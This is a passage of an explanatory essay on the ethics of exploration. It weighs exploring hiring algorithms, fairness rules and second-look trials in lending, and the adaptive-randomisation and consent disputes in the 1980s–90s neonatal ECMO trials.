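Li and colleagues call the exploring algorithm a Pareto improvement on the recruiters because it raises both representation and the share of interviewees hired. They conclude that the recruiters were choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same racial groups, which left the firm room to improve both. These gains are averages, though, and the change is not a strict Pareto improvement because some applicants lose interviews that the recruiters would have given them.

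Compared with relying on its recruiters, the firm gives up nothing by exploring. Compared with using the predicted-best algorithm, it gives up about five hires in every hundred interviews, or about 16 per cent of that algorithm's hires. Any later benefit should be weighed against this loss, because a firm that can build the exploring algorithm can also build the predicted-best one, which needs the same data and one step fewer. A manager who reports only the gain over the recruiters leaves the loss out.

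The exploring algorithm easily beats the recruiters' 10 per cent, which was this firm's existing standard. This result counts against the common argument that a firm would have to lower its standards to hire more widely.

Which applicants lose interviews also depends on the baseline. Compared with the recruiters' choices, nearly all the interviews that move to Black and Hispanic applicants come from Asian applicants, who lose about 320 of the 2,275 interviews. Compared with the predicted-best algorithm's choices, Asian applicants lose about 290 and White applicants about 160. A White applicant who complained of losing an interview to exploration would usually be comparing the result with that of an algorithm the firm had never used.

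Even the five points are uncertain. Li and colleagues compared the interviewees each algorithm ranked in its top quarter. Where the algorithms disagreed, the firm had hired 14 per cent of the exploring algorithm's choices and 10 per cent of the predicted-best algorithm's. The difference is not statistically clear, but there is no sign that exploring lowered the hiring rate.

The firm also probably would not hire three times as many people. On average it interviews about eleven applicants per opening and hires about one, so a rate of 32 per cent would mean three or four hires per opening. Unless it has many unfilled posts, it would more likely fill the same jobs with fewer interviews. For a hundred hires, the recruiters need about 1,000 interviews, the predicted-best algorithm about 310 and the exploring algorithm about 370, so exploration would add about sixty interviews compared with the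 predicted-best algorithm.

### Whether learning repays the loss

In theory, an exploring algorithm eventually outperforms one that only exploits, because its total regret grows more slowly. But Li and colleagues point out that the exploiting algorithm may do as well or better if applicants' prospects are stable and the firm already has plenty of data. The gains from exploring may also take longer to appear than a firm is willing to wait.

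They found no evidence that either algorithm learned anything in the sixteen months they studied. The predicted-best algorithm's choices seemed to get worse over time while the exploring algorithm's held steady, and by the end the two were about equal, but the estimates were too noisy to tell them apart at any point. These estimates are running averages, so it is not clear why the overall gap between 32 and 27 per cent had vanished by the end. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees did not fall, which suggests that they were doing well enough for similar applicants to keep being selected.

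The study's design makes learning hard to detect. If the exploring algorithm selected fifty theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five, whereas in a live system it would learn from all fifty.

Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations with invented outcomes. In one, Black applicants' chance of being hired if interviewed rose steadily through 2018 until it reached 100%, while other groups' chances stayed the same. The exploring algorithm adapted quickly and was soon selecting almost only Black applicants for interviews. The predicted-best algorithm adapted much later because it had selected so few Black applicants that it had little data on their rising success.

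The exploring algorithm's advantage depends on which group changes. When Li and colleagues made White or Asian applicants improve, the predicted-best algorithm also detected the change quickly, because it already interviewed many of them. The exploring algorithm was slower for a while to interview more of them, because it still used some interviews on groups it had less data on. When they made Black or Hispanic applicants' prospects fall, the exploring algorithm's predictions dropped fast, but it kept interviewing a few of these applicants to collect more data, which led to somewhat fewer hires.

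The later gain appears in simulations where one neglected group improves dramatically, but not in the firm's own records. If exploration reduced hires by five per hundred interviews for sixteen months and then raised them by two per hundred, the firm would need another forty months to make up the loss, even without discounting later hires. A firm whose jobs change quickly might gain more, but it would also have to keep exploring.

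Employers may learn from other policies too. Li and colleagues cite Conrad Miller's 2017 finding that temporary affirmative action can produce lasting gains in minority representation, and Warren Whatley's similar finding about firms that began hiring Black workers around the First World War. Both findings count against the examples of fading gains from Italy and laboratory experiments, though neither involved an algorithm.

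### Hires, job performance and live trials

The study measured success by whether the firm hired the applicant. If interviewers are prejudiced against a group, its members will seem to have poor prospects, and neither algorithm will detect the mistake. The measure also favours applicants who are likely to accept an offer. When Li and colleagues retrained the algorithms to predict offers alone, the pattern was much the same. Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 2 per cent of the predicted-best algorithm's choices and about 15 per cent of the exploring algorithm's.

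How well people did once hired is harder to judge, because the firm had performance ratings for only 180 of the recruits in the analysis and promotion records for 233. In this small group, people the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get top ratings. Those the algorithms favoured did somewhat better, but most of the differences could be due to chance.

Nobody appears to have published a field trial of the exploring algorithm or a replication at another firm. Li and colleagues looked for companies using such methods and found none. The closest field evidence is on ordinary machine learning. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports an experiment in white-collar hiring where the candidates an algorithm selected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, 18 per cent more likely to accept it, and more productive once hired. The gains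 came from non-traditional candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past.

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, an earlier version of that work, explains that inconsistency helps because erratic recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject. This amounts to unplanned exploration, and an algorithm can learn from the results. An algorithm that selects only the candidates it predicts will be best therefore compares less well with recruiters in the long run. Once it replaces them, the accidental experiments end, and the firm has to explore on purpose or stop learning about the people it rejects.

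Other trials test different tools. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment on recorded interviews that AI assesses. WorkRise, a research network on jobs, describes a planned experiment that will use predictive models to find overlooked people among employers' existing applicants. Randomly assigning some openings to the exploring algorithm and others to the one that picks the predicted-best candidates would give better evidence about exploration than either trial, and Li and colleagues name random assignment as the ideal test.

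### If every firm did the same

Li and colleagues warn that their results are for one firm acting alone. An employer that explores may find good candidates whom its rivals overlook, but this advantage might shrink if all its rivals explored in the same way and competed for the same people. From a utilitarian point of view, some of the firm's gain is not a gain to society, because hiring a good analyst before a competitor does only changes where the analyst works. Society gains more when the person would otherwise have been out of work or in a job that wasted their skills.

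When employers use similar software, the same people may also be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, which asks applicants to play online games and compares their play with that of people already in the job. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. People would have to apply for 25 positions for fewer than one applicant in a thousand to be rejected everywhere.

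Those algorithms did not explore, and one that did would help some of the applicants they rejected. But if many firms bought the same exploring algorithm, trained on similar records, it would pass over the same applicants with ordinary backgrounds at each firm. The applicants who narrowly missed admission to Berkeley mostly had good alternatives, but an applicant who gets the same low score from every employer does not.

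### Who pays for the exploration

If the estimates are right, the firm's staff must do about sixty extra interviews per hundred hires. The firm also gets most of the benefit, in better predictions about future applicants. This makes hiring an easier case than admissions at a public university that asks one generation of applicants to give up places for the sake of another.

Displaced applicants also lose something, but each loses less than DeFunis did, because an interview is only a chance of a job. Among actual interviewees, the firm had hired about one in ten of the people whom only the predicted-best algorithm placed in its top quarter, so a typical displaced applicant might lose a one-in-ten chance. The total loss is still substantial when the firm moves hundreds of interviews, and it falls more heavily on Asian applicants, partly because so many people like them have applied before.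 This is not a judgement on their ability, but a firm that includes race in the formula is still marking them down for their race. Removing race from the data avoids this, but the firm then interviews fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. How far an algorithm should spread the losses from exploration between groups is a separate question, which matters more when the loss is physical harm.

The remaining burden falls on interviewees with poor prospects, whom the firm interviews mainly to learn from them. They spend time preparing, and most are rejected. The firm does not tell them that their interview is partly an experiment, though consent matters more in medicine, where a wrong choice can kill. The interviewees applied for the job and have a real chance of getting it. On average, the applicants chosen by the exploring algorithm had a better chance than those the recruiters actually interviewed.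 A failed interview also does less damage than the unaffordable loan that worried Card and Smith, because it leaves the applicant with no debt.

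## Loans to applicants below the profitable cut-off

A borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, so a lender that approves people below its usual cut-off can harm the people it means to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models when this happens.

### Two break-even points

Each applicant in the model has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. The lender earns interest when a borrower repays and loses much more when one defaults. Repayment also raises the borrower's score, and default lowers it.

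Suppose the lender gains 1 or loses 4 on each loan, and the borrower's score rises by 75 points or falls by 150, as in one of the cases that Liu and colleagues tested. For a borrower who repays with probability *p*,

lender's expected profit = p − 4 × (1 − p)

expected change in score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

The lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 80 per cent, and the borrower's score at about 67 per cent.

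| Chance of repayment | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 |

Between the two break-even points, the lender accepts an expected loss and the borrower can expect to gain. If the lender makes 100 loans to applicants with a 75 per cent chance of repaying, 75 borrowers repay and gain 5,625 points in total, while 25 default and lose 3,750. The average borrower gains about 19 points, but the 25 who default would have been better off if the lender had turned them down. Below 67 per cent, both sides can expect to lose, so only a benefit to somebody else could justify the loan.

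The basic model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, but Liu and colleagues note that it can also include a score penalty for refusal. If being refused lowered the score by 20 points, perhaps because the applicant then fell behind on other bills, a loan would give a better expected score to anyone with more than a 58 per cent chance of repaying.

### When equal approval rates help or harm

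A common fairness rule requires a lender to approve two groups at the same rate, but lets it choose the most profitable such rate. Liu and colleagues prove that this rule can make the disadvantaged group better off than ordinary profit-seeking would, leave it no better off, or lower its average score. As the lender lowers its cut-off for the group, the group's average score rises until the cut-off reaches the point where a loan is expected to leave a borrower's score unchanged, and then falls.

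Suppose the repayment chances in group D are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and those in group A from 80 to 100 per cent. A profit-seeking lender approves 20 per cent of D and everyone in A, which raises D's average score by 10.5 points. If the lender must approve both groups at the same rate, the effect on D depends on D's share of the applicants.

| D's share of applicants | Most profitable common approval rate | Change in D's average score |
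|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | +12.5 |
| 28.6% | 47% | +10.5 |
| 20% | 56% | +6.9 |
| 12.5% | 67% | 0 |
| 5% | 83% | −15.6 |

The lender can equalise the rates by refusing good customers in group A or by accepting bad risks in group D. When D is small, refusing customers in A costs more, so the lender approves many people in D who will probably default. The rule is therefore most dangerous to D when D is a small minority.

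When the groups are the same size, the lender now refuses two-thirds of A, all of whom it would have approved before. D's average score ends up 2 points higher than under profit-seeking, while A's ends up 30 points lower. The refused members of A are displaced even though the lender had enough money for everyone.

Liu and colleagues also tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the lender was so cautious that equal rates no longer caused a decline. The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points. The test shows that the harm could happen in a realistic population,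 but not that any lender's policy has caused it.

Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's good payers. In the test on real scores it did not lower the Black group's average score, but in other conditions it can reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. Suppose group D has 200 people who repay with probability 0.95 and 800 who repay with probability 0.05, while group A has 500 people at 0.9 and 500 at 0.6. A profit-seeking lender approves the 200 in D and the 500 in A who repay with probability 0.9, which covers 83 per cent of the good payers in D but only 60 per cent of those in A. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these shares is to stop lending to about 55 of the 200 safest people in D.

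If credit scores understate how reliable a group is, the lender approves too few of its members, and either rule is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest trying to raise the group's average score directly. The lender decides how much profit to give up, then lowers D's cut-off until it has given up that amount or reached the borrowers' break-even point. In the first example, reaching that point means approving 133 more people in every 1,000 members of D, about 36 of whom would default. The lender loses 44 per cent of its profit from the group. D's average rises by 2 points, as it did under the equal-rate rule when the groups were the same size, but without the lender refusing anyone in A to achieve this.

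This approach requires a good forecast of how each loan will change a borrower's score. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, designed an algorithm for cases where the forecast is uncertain. It limits the probability of producing a rule with an unfair long-term effect to a level the user chooses.

### The price of fairness in one round and in many

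Jabbari and Wang build on this model and sort applicants into four categories. With the figures above, the categories are as follows.

| Category | Lender's expected result | Expected change in score | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rise | 80% or more |
| Investment candidates | Loss | Rise | 67% to 80% |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Fall | Below 67% |
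| Extractive candidates | Gain | Fall | Nobody |

The last category is empty because Jabbari and Wang, like Liu and colleagues, assume that the chance of repayment must be higher for the lender to profit than for the borrower's score to rise on average. A lender that charged enough interest could profit from lending to people whose scores it expected to fall.

Their limit on the gap between two groups' average scores can cost a lender almost all its profit in a single round, as an example adapted from their proof shows. Suppose everyone in group A is certain to repay and everyone in group B has a 67 per cent chance of repaying. The groups' averages are 1 point apart, and the limit is 5. Lending to B does not raise its average, so the lender can stay within the limit only by restricting loans to A. Each loan to a member of A adds 75 points to that person's score, so the lender can approve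 only about 5 per cent of A. It loses about 95 per cent of its profit, and nobody in B benefits.

This example is extreme, because one point in score separates people who are certain to repay from people who default a third of the time. Jabbari and Wang prove a similar result for groups that differ only in a small fraction of their members, but only when the permitted gap is small enough that lending to that fraction would break the rule. In their tests on real and simulated scores, the price of fairness fell to zero once the rule allowed a wide enough gap, and the real scores needed a wider gap than the simulated ones. These tests assumed that the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score, which may not be true of real borrowers.

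The net loss from these loans can shrink over many rounds because borrowers improve. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and an applicant with a 75 per cent chance of repaying will have a 90 per cent chance next time if they repay the first loan. The lender expects to lose 0.25 on the first loan and to earn 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 on the second, so it expects to be ahead after two rounds. Under Jabbari and Wang's investment policies, the lender keeps lending to people whose scores should rise until nearly all of them reach the maximum score. Over enough rounds, the early losses become a negligible share of total profit. This calculation does not discount later profits, and it assumes that borrowers do not move to a rival once they have become good customers.

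The proof for the first of these policies depends on some strong assumptions.

- No lender ever approves anyone in the unprofitable and degrading category. Those people stay where they are, and the rule must permit a gap wide enough to allow for them.
- People the lender does approve almost never default. If the better-off group leads by 10 points on a 100-point scale, their chance of default has to be well below 10 per cent.
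- Each repayment cuts a borrower's chance of defaulting next time by at least two-thirds, and people with the maximum score always repay.

The policy also excludes anyone who defaults once. This has little effect if defaults are very rare, but if borrowers have a 75 per cent chance of repaying, it would exclude a quarter of them after the first round, just after their scores had fallen by 150 points. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their measure covers group averages and does not guarantee fairness to individuals.

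Their second policy doesn't assume that defaults are rare, but it requires the expected change in score to be positive at every score, which rules out the harm that worried Liu and colleagues. It also requires the lender to make many loans to each person before updating that person's score. For a hundred rounds and score changes of 75 and 150, their formula gives more than 5,000 loans per person before each update.

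They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Their investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit, although the simulated borrowers did not improve as quickly as the first proof requires. This suggests that the result can hold even when the proofs' conditions are not fully met. But the population was invented, and they used real credit scores only in the single-round tests. If the result holds for real borrowers, a patient lender would make these loans out of self-interest. Jabbari and Wang add that the lender must be able to absorb the initial loss, which a small lender may not be able to do.

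### Fairness towards people the lender rejected

A lender that wants to lend between the two break-even points needs to know how likely those applicants are to repay, but it has no repayment records for people it has always rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a lender can appear fair among the people it approved while being unfair to the population as a whole. For example, equality of opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of good payers in each group, but if it looks only at approved people, that share is 100 per cent in every group by definition.

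The method predicts how rejected applicants would have behaved and allows for errors in those predictions. Suppose a lender rejects 80 per cent of one group and underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 10 percentage points, while its predictions for the other group are right on average. Its estimate of the gap between the two groups' repayment rates is then wrong by 8 points. To reduce such errors, the algorithm gives the lender an incentive to approve some applicants it is unsure about. In simulations based partly on real data, the algorithm did about as well as a version given every applicant's true outcome.

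The method assumes that the lender's records include everything that both influenced past approvals and helps predict repayment. This may be false where loan officers use their own judgement. Exploration also means lending to some people who will fail to repay, which is the harm Card and Smith feared.

### A second look at rejected applicants in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) describe an experiment they designed with a South African lender, in which the lender approved people it had rejected. The company made small four-month loans to low-income workers at an annual rate of 200 per cent. A borrower who took 1,000 rand paid back 1,470. The median loan was 40 per cent of the borrower's monthly income.

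In late 2004, eight branches received applications from about 3,000 new customers. Loan officers approved 1,405 and rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable. The remaining 787 were marginal rejections. Software randomly chose 325 of these for the officers to approve and 462 for them to keep rejecting. The officers, whose pay depended partly on repayment, approved only 172 of the 325 (53 per cent). A survey company with no ties to the lender interviewed 80 per cent of the 787 households six to twelve months later.

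Karlan and Zinman compared everyone in the two groups, including people the officers still refused, so the effects on actual borrowers were probably about twice as large as these.

| Outcome | Effect of a second look |
|---|---|
| Applicant working | 11 percentage points higher |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | 5.8 points lower |
| Household income above the poverty line | 7.4 points higher |
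| Applicant had a credit score after two years | 6.7 points higher |
| Reported stress | about 8% higher |

The effects on poverty and stress could be due to chance. Everyone in the study had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs, perhaps by paying for transport or car repairs. Credit scores did not change measurably over two years, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 11 points. At the repayment rate in the trial, Liu and colleagues' figures would imply a rise of about 11 points per borrower, or about 6 averaged over everyone who got a second look. The trial was probably too small to detect a rise of that size.

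Two accounts of the same trial disagree about its effects on mental health. Karlan and Zinman found worse mental health among women but not men. J-PAL's summary, *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, reports no significant effect on women, and more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men. A software fault left nearly half the sample without these measures, so neither result is reliable.

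The lender also profited from the marginal loans, making about $32 on each. Of the marginal borrowers, 71.5 per cent repaid in full, compared with 76.4 per cent of ordinary new customers. The marginal borrowers fell below the officers' cut-off but, on average, above the lender's true break-even point. The trial is therefore good evidence that a lender can wrongly reject profitable customers, but it did not test loans that a lender correctly expects to lose money on.

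The interest rate helps to explain the profit. Before staff costs, the lender would have broken even with 68 per cent of borrowers repaying if defaulters had paid back nothing, and with only 57 per cent if defaulters had made one of the four payments on average. The second figure is below the borrowers' break-even point in Liu and colleagues' example, so a lender charging this much might well find extractive candidates.

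About 49 of the 172 borrowers did not repay in full. The lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus, and defaulters could also face frequent calls from collection agents, court summonses and deductions from their wages. A randomised trial can't measure the effect on these borrowers separately, because nobody knows which people in the comparison group would have defaulted. Some of the 49 could therefore have been seriously harmed even though the average result was good.

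The applicants had asked for the loans, but they did not know that an officer had first rejected them or that a computer had prompted staff to reconsider. The lender did not state the annual interest rate, which the law did not require. Some applicants might have decided against borrowing if they had known how staff rated their chances of repaying.

A second trial gave less encouraging results. A lender in Manila randomly accepted some marginally creditworthy entrepreneurs. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, a Financial Access Initiative paper by Karlan and Zinman, reports mixed effects, with some evidence of higher profits, apparently because the businesses shed unproductive workers. A study of borrowers' outcomes alone would leave out those workers' losses.

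### Who should bear the defaults

Applicants between the two break-even points have a reason to accept the gamble. Anyone with a 75 per cent chance of repaying can expect to gain, and the winners and losers come from the same group of willing applicants. If borrowers know the odds, this is a stronger ex ante defence than any that could be offered to the displaced applicants in earlier cases. It fails for someone with a 60 per cent chance, who can expect to lose.

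A lender can also make default less damaging to the borrower. If a default lowered the borrower's credit score by 75 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even repayment probability would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. But other lenders rely on credit scores, so if this lender reported defaults less severely, those lenders would bear some of the risk without knowing it.

The lender is better placed than the borrower to bear the financial loss, since it has the data and chose to make the loan. It could also pass the loss on to its other customers. A hundred loans with a 75 per cent chance of repayment lose 25 units, which a thousand other borrowers could cover by each paying an extra 2.5 per cent of the lender's usual gain on a repaid loan. Dworkin recommended this kind of spreading for tuition fees, and it is much gentler than refusing good customers to equalise approval rates. However,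 a competitor without such loans could undercut the lender, so this would probably work only if all lenders had to do it. The South African lender charged everyone in the trial a high rate, so the borrowers who repaid, most of them poor, paid for those who did not.

If the aim is a public benefit, such as a more equal society, taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay. The state could cover part of each default. If it paid a quarter of the lender's loss, the lender would break even at a 75 per cent repayment rate. If it paid half, the lender would break even at 67 per cent, which is also the borrower's break-even point. Paying more than half would encourage the lender to approve people who could expect to be harmed, and a full guarantee would make every loan profitable for the lender. Even if it paid only half, the state would pay more than necessary on loans to safer borrowers. On a hundred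 loans with a 75 per cent repayment rate, it would pay out 50 units, twice what the lender would otherwise have lost.

A guarantee to the lender does not help the 25 borrowers who default. When a lender knowingly approves people below its cut-off for the sake of a wider benefit, those who default have a good claim to partial cancellation of their debt.

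## Newborn babies in the ECMO trials

In the 1980s, American doctors tested ECMO, a new treatment, on newborn babies with failing lungs. People who take out a loan have applied for it, but in two of these trials the doctors asked only some of the parents for consent. They expected most of these babies to die on ordinary care, so the choice of treatment could decide whether a baby lived.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the lungs for a few days. A machine draws blood from the baby through a tube in the neck, passes it through an artificial lung that adds oxygen, then warms it and pumps it back. This lets the baby's own lungs rest instead of taking more damage from a ventilator. The baby needs a drug to stop the blood clotting in the machine, and this drug raises the risk of bleeding in the brain.

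### Drawing treatments from an urn

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues already favoured ECMO when they began the University of Michigan trial reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985). In earlier work at three centres, 28 of 40 babies who weighed more than 2 kilograms and seemed about to die had survived on ECMO. They planned the trial assuming that ECMO would save 90 per cent of the babies and conventional care 10 per cent. Worrall (2008) explains in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* that they nevertheless believed doctors elsewhere would accept ECMO only after a randomised trial.

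Their compromise was randomised play-the-winner, a rule that no clinical study had used before. It works like drawing balls from an urn.

1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care.
2. For each new baby, a statistician draws a ball at random, notes the treatment and puts the ball back.
3. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, the statistician adds an ECMO ball. If a baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional care, the statistician adds a conventional ball.
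4. Once the statistician has added ten balls of one kind, the drawing stops and every later baby gets that treatment.

| Baby | ECMO balls and conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 to 9 | 4 and 1, rising to 9 and 1 | 80% to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
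| 10 | 10 and 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | 100% | ECMO | Both survived |

All eleven babies on ECMO lived to leave hospital, though three died later, one of them after a brain haemorrhage during the treatment. (Accounts that mention only nine babies on ECMO leave out the last two, whom the urn did not assign.)

If ECMO always worked and conventional care never did, the urn would gain an ECMO ball after every baby, whichever treatment the baby got. On average, two babies in ten would get conventional care, compared with five under a coin toss. But there would be a 9 per cent chance that none of the ten got conventional care, and a 27 per cent chance that only one did. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, about three babies in ten would have got conventional care.

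Many doctors found the result unconvincing. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, recalls that commentators objected to a comparison with a single baby, who was also the sickest in the study. In the same year, another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with the same kind of lung failure had survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

### A limit of four deaths

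Ware, a statistician, and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals in Boston decided to run another trial. Their records showed that 11 of 13 babies with severe lung failure had died in 1982 and 1983, all on conventional care. They therefore planned to limit deaths in the comparison by assigning babies to the two treatments in equal numbers until four had died on one of them, and then giving every later baby the other.

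By the fourth death on conventional care, six of the ten babies on that treatment had survived, as had all nine on ECMO. The hospitals then treated 20 more babies with ECMO, and 19 survived. The trial's medical report, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989), gives overall survival as 97 per cent with ECMO and 60 per cent without it. At the 85 per cent death rate in the old records, the fourth death would have come after about five babies on conventional care. It came after ten, perhaps because Ware's team had found that rate by searching the records for a group with high mortality.

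Statisticians criticized the trial for opposite reasons. *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a set of lecture slides by the Harvard doctor and ethicist Truog, quotes Donald Berry, who thought no baby should have received conventional care. Colin Begg thought the researchers had stopped using conventional care too soon.

Ware used a calculation to defend the decision to stop randomising. He started by assuming that ECMO was equally likely to be better than, worse than or the same as conventional care. Given the 19 results, the chance that it was worse was only 1 per cent. Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same method to the ten babies the Michigan urn had assigned, and also got 1 per cent. Royall argued that if this figure made it wrong to randomise a twentieth baby at Harvard, it had already been wrong to randomise the first.

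This is a strong objection to Ware's reasoning. But the calculation also starts by assuming that every survival rate on conventional care is equally likely, and the Michigan trial added only one death as evidence about that rate. A doctor who knew about the 15 survivors on modified ventilation could reasonably have started with a higher opinion of conventional care and wanted more evidence.

### Whose parents the doctors asked

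Both trials used a procedure that the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. The researchers randomised each baby first and then asked the parents for consent only if the baby was assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues reasoned that doctors need consent only for the new treatment. They also wanted to spare parents from choosing between options they could not fully understand, and from blaming themselves if the baby died. Ware adds that the ordinary procedure, in which parents consent before randomisation, would have frightened them by asking them to agree to invasive surgery that their baby might not receive. At Harvard, the parents of the ten babies on conventional care did not know that their babies were in a trial.

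Two ethics boards approved the Harvard design, but a federal office that protects research subjects later reprimanded the hospital. According to Truog, the office's director said the hospital's board had "made decisions that rightfully belonged to the parents."

Truog gives the best case for the hospital, which is that the trial did not change how doctors treated the control babies. The neonatal unit had never offered ECMO, though surgeons and anaesthetists two floors below were already using it for babies with a different condition. Compared with having no trial, the control babies lost nothing. But if the hospital had offered ECMO to every eligible baby, three or four more of the ten control babies would probably have lived. As with the hiring algorithms, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. The parents had an interest in knowing about both baselines, since they might have pressed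 for ECMO if they had known the hospital had it.

Royall thought withholding the information was "a grave error." Zelen's procedure spares parents a frightening question before the random draw, but it does not justify keeping the result from them afterwards. Some parents might have refused conventional care if the doctors had told them, and the trial might have failed. Royall accepted this possibility and quoted Angell's view that some valid trials may not be ethically possible.

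An article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Should Zelen pre-randomised consent designs be used in some neonatal trials?* (1999), argues that asking parents for consent can harm them by adding to their anxiety and by disappointing those whose babies do not get the new treatment. *Zelen randomization* (1999) describes interviews with 44 parents whose babies had been in a neonatal trial with ordinary consent. They divided evenly for and against Zelen's procedure, but the parents it is supposed to protect, those with babies in the control group, were more often against it.

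### The British trial

Doctors in Britain ran a larger trial from 1993 to 1995, with 185 babies from 55 hospitals. They randomly assigned each baby to transfer to one of five ECMO centres or to continued care at the original hospital. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. Babies had an equal chance of either assignment throughout the trial, but an independent committee monitored the results and recommended stopping early when ECMO's advantage was clear.

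| Trial | Survived on ECMO | Survived on conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Harvard, later phase | 19 of 20 | None treated |
| Britain | 63 of 93 | 38 of 92 |

Only 11 babies received conventional care in the American trials, but these trials did not persuade doctors elsewhere. According to Truog, the British researchers thought another trial was necessary because the American ones were inconclusive and their adaptive designs might have introduced bias. The British trial then assigned 92 more babies to conventional care. If those babies had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more of them would have lived.

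A larger balanced trial in Michigan might have prevented this, though British doctors could still have doubted that an American result applied to their own hospitals. Royall had criticised such doubts at Harvard, pointing out that anyone who will not learn from another hospital's patients has no reason to expect other hospitals to learn from a new trial.

### Individual ethics, collective ethics and equipoise

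Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz gave the two sides of this conflict their usual names, collective ethics and individual ethics, which Sim (2019) discusses in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. Experimenters follow collective ethics if they seek the greatest total benefit for the group, and individual ethics if they seek the greatest benefit for each patient at the time of treatment. A doctor who follows individual ethics always gives the treatment that looks best on present evidence, which is pure exploitation. A trial that explores seems to need collective ethics, because later patients get most of the benefit of the knowledge.

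Equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better, is the standard way to reconcile the two. Charles Fried's version requires the individual researcher to be uncertain. Benjamin Freedman's version, clinical equipoise, requires only that the medical community has not agreed, even if each doctor has a preference. The Michigan team was not uncertain in Fried's sense, because it expected 90 per cent of babies to survive with ECMO and 10 per cent with conventional care. Truog thinks probably nobody at Harvard was either, because the neonatologists there distrusted ECMO while the surgeons and anaesthetists favoured it. But that disagreement meets Freedman's requirement. A baby whose doctor believed in ECMO might have received conventional care from another doctor in the same hospital.

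As long as the profession is divided, no randomised patient suffers a short-term loss that the profession as a whole foresaw. This standard is stricter than the utilitarian one, under which a trial that every expert expected to harm its participants could be approved if later patients gained enough.

### The dispute over adaptive allocation

The urn rule kept randomising babies after the results had begun to favour ECMO. Alex London, whose argument Sim sets out, thinks an adaptive trial can do this without abandoning equipoise. If some responsible experts would prescribe treatment A and others treatment B, it is reasonable to give a patient either one outright, and so also reasonable to assign them at any odds in between. London sees the changing odds as a model of an ideal health system in which experts change their minds as evidence comes in. If 60 of 100 experts favour A, a patient who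 picks one of them at random has a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and that chance rises to 90 per cent when 90 of them favour it.

The odds in the Michigan urn did not reflect the number of experts on each side. By the tenth baby they were ten to one for ECMO, although many specialists remained sceptical even after Bartlett and colleagues had published. London's argument still permits those odds.

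Sim concentrates on the more common defence, that each new result disturbs equipoise and the odds of assignment must shift in response. Sim argues that, on this view, shifting the odds doesn't go far enough. If the evidence is good enough to lower the odds of receiving the worse-looking treatment, investigators should explain why anybody still receives it. Royall made the same point, saying the next patient should get the better treatment "not just with high probability, but with certainty." Supporters can reply that most participants get the better treatment, but this again relies on collective ethics, because it justifies the trial by its total results.

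The Michigan trial also gave the first baby a 50 per cent chance of ECMO and the tenth a 91 per cent chance, only because the first fell ill earlier. Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman, whom Sim cites, object that sicker patients cannot safely wait for the odds to improve before joining a trial. They also worry that some people will mistake random assignment for a doctor's judgement of what they personally need. In an adaptive trial, this mistake is likely to be worst among those who get the treatment that is doing badly. Researchers also have to update what they tell participants, including those already enrolled, whenever the odds change.

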